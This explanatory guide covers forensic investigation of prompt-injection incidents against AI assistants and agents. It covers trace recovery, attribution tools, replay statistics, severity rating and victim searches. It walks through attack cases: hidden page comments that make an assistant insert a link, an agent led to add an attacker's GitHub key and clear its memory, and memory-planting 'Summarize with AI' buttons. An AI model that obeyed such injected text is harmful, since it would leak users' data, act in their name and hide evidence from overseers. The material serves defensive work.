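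Whether there is a notifiable breach also depends on what explains the apparent leak. If the assistant invented a patient, it exposed no real patient's data. Leaking a system prompt that contains only instructions about tone may be a security incident, but it isn't a breach of personal data. An account takeover can be a notifiable breach even though the assistant worked correctly, because an intruder could read the owner's conversations.

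A report of a stranger's data therefore can't wait in the general queue until someone reproduces it. A person with access to the records should look at it on the day it arrives, save the trace and write down the time of each finding. Those times will matter if a regulator later asks when the company knew. In a case like Uzonyi's, the regulator might also ask which evidence in the later review the first reviewer could not have checked on the day the report arrived.

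## Confirming a prompt injection and finding the other victims

An analyst can often confirm a leak by finding the stranger's record, but to confirm a prompt injection, she has to show that a particular piece of text caused the assistant's behaviour, which usually takes an experiment. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, points out that ordinary security incident plans assume software behaves the same way every time. A language model may follow a hidden instruction in one run and ignore it in the next.

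The investigation has five steps:

1. Recover the trace.
2. List every piece of outside text in the context.
3. Find text that could have caused the behaviour.
4. Replay the interaction in isolation, with that text and without it.
5. Compare how often the behaviour occurs.

### Recovering what the model read

The comment that caused Ines's link was in a web page, which reached the model as a tool result. *ARGUS* (2026), a paper about defending agents, lists five other routes: retrieved documents, memory records, installed skills (add-on packages of instructions), tool descriptions and messages from other agents. A hostile tool description is easy to overlook because the software usually loads tool descriptions at the start, so it can affect a conversation in which the tool never runs.

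The analyst needs each piece of text as the model received it, because a screenshot of the insurance page wouldn't show the white letters. She also needs the model version, its settings and whatever was in the assistant's memory for that user at the time.

Many logs don't record this much detail. Microsoft warns that attempts to reach sensitive information can go unnoticed without proper logging (Help Net Security, *Microsoft details AI prompt abuse techniques targeting AI assistants*). Even a complete list of events may not show how they are connected. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) gives the example of a log that shows an agent reading a web page and later sending an email, but not whether the recipient's address came from the page, the user or the model's own reasoning.

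*Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes a case that began with a user's report. GPT-Researcher, an open-source program that writes research summaries, had produced one summary with false information, while its other summaries were fine. The user sent the summary, a log and the program's source code. The analyst considered whether the model had made something up, someone had manipulated the web pages, or someone had poisoned the knowledge base (the program's own document collection). The analyst could rule out the first two from the log, but it didn't record which part of the program had loaded the bad document. The source code had 1,895 places where outside data might enter. Clues in the log cut this to 1,518, which would still have taken hours to check by hand.

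The tool Origin sorts a program's code by the kind of source it handles, so an analyst can ask for only the parts that read the knowledge base. In eight test incidents across five programs, it led to the correct entry point every time. If the program logs what passes through that point, the analyst can identify the one file to delete from a collection of hundreds. If it doesn't, she can tell the developers where to add logging. Eight incidents is a small test. Origin also covers only programs that follow a fixed sequence of steps, not agents that choose their own next step.

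### Tracing the behaviour to a piece of text

A prompt injection is easiest to confirm when the assistant's output repeats a distinctive detail from the injected text. The web address in Ines's summary appears, letter for letter, in the hidden comment, and the model is very unlikely to have invented it. Praise for a brand of earbuds is harder to trace, because a word like "best" could have come from anywhere.

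Searching the context for typical injection phrases helps only with crude attacks. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) reports that detectors did about as well as guessing when the hostile text misrepresented the situation instead of telling the model to ignore its instructions. An analyst therefore has to look for any text that could explain the symptom, even if it doesn't read like a command.

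*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) starts from a bad output, which a user may have reported, and ranks the passages in the context by how much they influenced it. It uses the model's attention weights, which indicate how strongly the model draws on each earlier word as it writes. In one test, the researchers split documents of about 11,000 words into 100-word passages and planted in five random places an instruction to give a wrong answer. Each method tested then returned its five highest-ranked passages.

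| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnTrace | 99% | 81% | 22 |
| Test each passage alone | 94% | 77% | 4 |
| Remove one passage at a time | 17% | 13% | 192 |
| Ask the model to cite its sources | 22% | 17% | 2 |

The recall figures understate how well the methods performed. Some copies of the instruction were split across two passages, so there were about six passages to find, and each method could name only five.

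Removing one passage at a time, the most obvious approach, did worst. If the attacker has planted five copies, removing one leaves four, and the output stays the same. Testing each passage alone avoids this and was almost as accurate as AttnTrace in a fifth of the time. But it can fail when the output depends on two passages together, such as one with a false claim and another with an instruction to trust the source of that claim. *TracLLM* (2025), an earlier method, combines several such tests, but took about 400 seconds per case in the same comparison.

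Wang and colleagues also removed the passages they had identified, to check that they were the right ones. Across six kinds of injection, the attacks' success rates fell from 57–86% to 1–3%. The model was small and the injected instructions were blunt, so real attacks on current assistants will probably be harder to trace.

Once the analyst knows which document is hostile, she may want to find the exact words that were injected. *PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) splits a document where its meaning shifts, looks for pieces that contain instructions, and marks any text after them that doesn't fit the rest. In four simulated workplaces, the method found 73% to 96% of the injected words, and 86% to 98% of the words it marked were injected. It did worst in a simulated Slack workspace, where deleting the marked words still cut the attack's success rate from 92% to 5%. The method assumes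 that the document contains an injection, and it doesn't show that the injection changed the answer.

#### Tracing an action through the logs

For agents, an investigation often starts with an action nobody requested. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to download some software and upload it to GitHub. Hidden text on the download page makes the agent add the attacker's key to the user's GitHub account and, some steps later, clear its own memory. In between, the agent continues the user's task. An investigator who notices only the cleared memory might restore it and leave the attacker with access to the account.

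AgentTracer works backwards from the suspicious action to the user's last request before it. It uses the agent's recorded reasoning to work out which result led to which action. It then checks each action against what the request allowed and traces any unauthorised action back to its origin. If the chain starts with outside content, AgentTracer classifies the incident as an injection. If it starts anywhere else, the agent may have misunderstood the request or made a mistake.

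Yao and colleagues tested AgentTracer on attacks hidden among 1,800 ordinary requests and 9,000 ordinary tool calls. In 94% of 600 cases, it found the exact log line where the hostile text had entered. It also scored 94% in a separate comparison on 100 attacks. The next best tool, AgentArmor, scored 76%, and Codex, a general coding agent, scored 70% by just reading the logs. NeuroTaint, the auditing tool from *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), scored 40%. Yao and colleagues had to rebuild some of the other tools from published descriptions, which may have lowered those tools' scores.

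All these test cases were successful attacks, so the 94% doesn't measure how often AgentTracer would wrongly trace an ordinary error to a harmless page. In a partial check on 100 logs without injections, AgentTracer wrongly marked 13 of 369 legitimate steps as unauthorised. The agents had really strayed from the request in another 25 steps. If an agent strays just after reading a web page, the chain could start at that page even though it contains no hostile text. This matters because most user reports will describe ordinary errors.

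AgentTracer also requires the agent's recorded reasoning, and it traces only tool calls. Ines's assistant just wrote a link, so the method wouldn't apply to her case.

### Replaying the interaction

Once tracing has identified a suspect passage, the analyst tests it by replaying the request. She uses a separate copy of the assistant whose tools return recorded results, so no email goes out and the attacker's server receives nothing. Then she runs the request again, replacing the suspect passage with harmless text of about the same length and keeping everything else the same.

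*AgentSentry* (2026) adds a useful variation, though it is designed to stop attacks rather than investigate them. It replays each step with the user's original request and with a neutral substitute, then repeats the tests with the outside content cleaned. If an agent still tries to forward the user's mail when given an unrelated request, the outside text is probably in control.

If the agent opens a page during the replay that it didn't open in the original run, the trace has no result for that page, and the analyst has to supply one or stop the run. Either choice can affect the measured rate, so she should note how many runs this happened in.

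The live page is less reliable evidence than the stored copy. The attacker may have edited it, and a server can detect an AI assistant from its network address or the way it identifies itself, then show it a different page from the one people see. If an analyst opens the address in a browser and finds a harmless article, that is very little evidence that the assistant saw the same thing.

If an old attack fails on an updated model, current users may be safe, but people who used last week's version could still be victims. Microsoft's researchers couldn't reproduce several behaviours that people had reported in Copilot, but that alone doesn't show the reports were wrong. To investigate such reports, a provider needs to keep old model versions available, along with the filters that ran with them.

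Earlier text in the context can also change the result. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes the public email challenge in which about 6,000 attempts failed. The assistant first handled emails in batches, and a few obvious attacks at the start of a batch made it more suspicious of the rest. Irarrázaval then gave each email a fresh context. The assistant had also written in its memory that the number of emails suggested a security exercise. An analyst needs to restore the victim's memory and earlier messages, but each run should start without any trace of the previous one.

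A model's wording is also partly random. Test software often turns this randomness off to make results repeatable, but then 20 runs may produce nearly identical answers and provide little more information than one. The replay should use the same randomness setting as the product.

### How many runs are enough

The formula for the chance of getting at least one report from a group of victims also applies to replays. If an injection succeeds with probability p in each independent run, the chance of seeing it succeed at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

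| True success rate | Chance of seeing it in 10 runs | Chance of seeing it in 20 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | Almost 100% | 5 |
| 20% | 89% | 99% | 14 |
| 10% | 65% | 88% | 29 |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 299 |

If a provider closes a report after ten failures, it will wrongly close 60% of reports about attacks that work 5% of the time.

If an attack never works in n runs, the same formula gives an upper limit on its true success rate. At 95% confidence, that limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. After 20 clean runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 14%. For Irarrázaval's 6,000 failed emails, the limit is about 0.05%, but that is an average over thousands of attempts, many of them clumsy. The best email could have had a much higher chance of working.

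#### Comparing the two rates

In Ines's case, the link appeared in 7 of 20 runs. Suppose the analyst also did 20 runs without the comment and saw no link. If the comment made no difference, the seven links could have appeared in any of the 40 runs, and the chance that all seven would be in the 20 with the comment is about 0.4%. With two links instead of seven, the chance would be 24%, so the comparison alone would be weak evidence. But the hidden comment is the only place in the context that contains the address, so even one appearance is strong evidence that the comment caused it.

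Biased advice is much harder to confirm. Say an assistant recommends a certain hotel in 30% of runs without the suspect text and 45% with it. The analyst would need about 160 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. A provider could afford that, but hardly anyone would do it for a complaint about a hotel unless other evidence pointed to an attack.

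#### OpenAI's 50% rule

OpenAI's bounty programme requires an injection to work at least half the time. This makes reports quick to check, because an attack that works half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs. The requirement also gives researchers a reason to submit polished work.

Even so, 20 runs are too few to place an attack reliably above or below the threshold. An attack with a true success rate of exactly 50% has about a 13% chance of succeeding seven times or fewer in 20 runs, so Ines's link might still qualify.

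The success rate alone is also a poor guide to the number of victims, because that number depends on how many people encounter the injected text. An attack that works 5% of the time compromises about 5,000 sessions in 100,000 exposures, while one that works half the time but reaches only ten people compromises about five.

Replay also can't rule out victims on a busy page. To be reasonably sure that the attack worked on fewer than ten of 100,000 visitors, the analyst would need to show a success rate below 0.01%, which would take about 30,000 runs in which the attack failed every time. It makes more sense to search the traces of past conversations that contained the attack text, because each one tested the attack with the model version and memory that the user actually had.

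### Injection, jailbreak, error or harmless text

The replay and the trace together usually separate four explanations.

| Explanation | What the analyst finds |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | An outsider's text is in the context, and the behaviour is more common with it than without it |
| The user's own jailbreak | The user wrote the instruction to get the model to break its content rules |
| Ordinary model error | The behaviour is just as common without the suspect text |
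| Planted instruction with no effect | Hostile text is in the context, but the behaviour doesn't match it and removing it changes nothing |

The user may not have written every instruction in their own message. The "Summarize with AI" buttons insert a company's text into the message, and people also paste in prompts they found online. The analyst should check whether the conversation began from a link with a pre-filled prompt and, if necessary, ask the user where the text came from.

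*AttriGuard* (2026) treats outside text as an injection when it determines the assistant's next action. In normal work, the user's request determines that action, and the outside text supplies facts and details. A false claim on a page, such as the one about the earbuds' battery, therefore isn't an injection by itself.

A page flagged by a detector still needs a replay, because the alarm doesn't show whether the attack worked. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) gave two open models 2,000 injections each and tested five detection methods that read a model's internal activity. They scored each method by the chance that it would rank a random attack above a random harmless input, so 0.5 is guessing. On the Qwen model, PIShield, which learned to recognise the presence of an injection, scored 0.90 for attacks that failed and only 0.64 for attacks that succeeded. Attention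 Tracker, which measures whether the model's attention has shifted away from the user's task, scored 0.69 for failed attacks and 0.95 for successful ones.

An alarm from PIShield is therefore decent evidence that someone planted text, but only weak evidence that the text had any effect. Attention Tracker would be more useful to an analyst who already has a complaint. Both need access to the model's internal activity. The provider has that access, but a shop using its model normally doesn't.

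A planted instruction that had no effect on one user may still affect others. The analyst should keep it on a watch list even if she closes the complaint as an ordinary error.

### How serious the attack is

Microsoft's published severity scale for flaws in its AI systems rates an injection Critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or take privileged actions in that user's name, without the user doing anything. It rates the injection Important if the attack needs a click or some other step from the user. The scale also lists injections that only influence what the assistant writes, but gives them neither rating. Microsoft assesses content problems separately, as in or out of scope, with no severity rating. It doesn't count extracting a system prompt as a vulnerability.

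This scale rates flaws partly by how easy they are to exploit. A provider handling an incident also has to consider how many people encountered the injected text and whether its effect persists, but the scale's ratings for injections include neither factor.

A prompt injection can do only as much harm as the assistant's access and permissions allow. In an example from OpenAI, an agent is answering a user's overnight email when a hostile message makes it find her bank statements and send them to the attacker. The same message could do far less harm through an assistant with no access to her mailbox. An analyst should therefore list the connected accounts and permissions in each affected conversation, because the same planted page may seriously harm a few visitors while only inconveniencing most of them.

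A weak attack can move up the list because of the number of exposures, as with the 5,000 compromised sessions, or because its effects persist. If an injection writes to memory, removing the hostile page doesn't help people who have already visited it. An attacker's key in a GitHub account also keeps working until somebody revokes it.

On Microsoft's scale, Ines's link would probably get neither rating, since the injection only added a sentence to a summary. But at least 42 people received the link and three opened it. If it led to a convincing fake login page, those three could have had their passwords stolen, so the provider should find out where the link led before setting a priority.

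### Turning one report into a search

Once the analyst has confirmed an injection, she can search other traces for its source, its destination or its action. The source is the page, email or file that carried the text. The destination is the web address, phone number or bank account the attacker wanted people to reach. The action is what the text told the assistant to do, such as saving a certain company to memory. Each search catches cases the others miss. For example, if an attacker plants the text on 50 pages but sends everyone to one address, a search for that address can find victims that a search for one of the pages would miss.

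She should also search the period before the attack. OpenAI says its monitors can sometimes catch people testing injections on its platform before they use them on anyone. An early conversation that contains the same hidden text may be the attacker's own test.

#### A production case

No provider seems to have published a case in which a user's complaint led to a list of victims. The best-documented production search is Microsoft's work on the "Summarize with AI" buttons, which started from links in email traffic.

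Because the buttons were built with free tools, such as a software package called CiteMET, the researchers could look for something more general than any one company's prompt. They published searches that customers can run on their own emails and Teams messages to find links that open an AI assistant with a prompt already filled in and containing a word such as "remember", "trusted" or "cite".

Another search shows which employees clicked such a link. It works for customers who use Safe Links, a Microsoft service that checks links when people click them. A click doesn't prove that the assistant saved anything, so the next step is to check each person's saved memories and delete the company's entry if it's there.

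These searches would match a harmless link that asks an assistant to summarise an article and cite its sources. Many of the buttons are on websites, where an email search won't find them. Microsoft suggests applying the same logic to web traffic logs and browser history. The searches cover up to 30 days of raw data, while a false memory can last much longer.

#### Estimating the victims a search missed

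Some victims will be missing because their traces have expired. Suppose the provider keeps a longer-lasting record of which pages its assistants opened, and this shows 300 visits to Ines's insurance page while the comment was there. Traces survive for only 120 of those visits, and they include all 42 known victims. At that rate of 35%, the other 180 visits probably produced about 63 more victims, plausibly between roughly 40 and 85. The provider can't tell which of the 180 visits these were, so it should warn everyone it can still identify from them.

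This assumes that the attack worked equally well throughout. If the provider updated the model halfway, it needs a separate rate for each version.

Two separate searches can also give an estimate of the total number of victims, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose a search by source finds 60 victims and a search by destination finds 50, with 40 on both lists. The destination search found two thirds of the victims on the source list. If it also found two thirds of all victims, there are 75 in total. Together the lists contain 70, so about five are missing. The estimate is too low if both searches tend to miss the same people, and both will miss anyone whose trace is gone.

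Tracing a memory-based attack means going further back, to the conversation in which the false memory was stored. Yao and colleagues tried this on 45 cases and found the right entry point in more than 85% of them, though they consider the sample too small to generalize from.

### Containing the attack and keeping it from coming back

The analyst should save copies of the hostile page and the affected traces before anyone blocks the page or the destination address, because the attacker may notice the block and delete the page. The provider can then stop its assistants from opening the page and from showing or contacting the destination address. If the hostile text is on a legitimate site, blocking only the affected page does less harm than blocking the whole site, and the site's owner needs to know about the text.

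Blocking an attack doesn't undo the damage it has already done. Depending on the attack, someone may still have to delete a saved memory, revoke a key, cancel a payment or change a password, and a warning to victims should say which. "Don't open the link at the end of your insurance summary, and change your password if you entered it there" is much more useful than a notice about suspicious activity.

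The provider can then use the confirmed case to improve its detectors. OpenAI says it can update its monitors rapidly to block newly discovered attacks. A rule that matches the exact comment will catch copies, but an attacker can get around it by rewording a sentence, so the provider should add reworded versions to its training and test examples. It also needs to add harmless text that looks similar, such as security tutorials that quote injections, or the detector will start blocking that text too.

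The stored interaction should also become a regression test, which the provider repeats before every release to check that an old fault hasn't returned. The test needs enough runs to show whether a fix worked. If Ines's attack worked in 7 of 20 runs before a fix and 2 of 20 afterwards, a drop at least that large would happen by chance about 6% of the time even if the fix did nothing. Even no successes in 20 runs would be consistent with a true rate of 14%. For an attack on a page with thousands of visitors, the provider might run the test 300 times, which could rule out any rate above about 1% if none succeeded.
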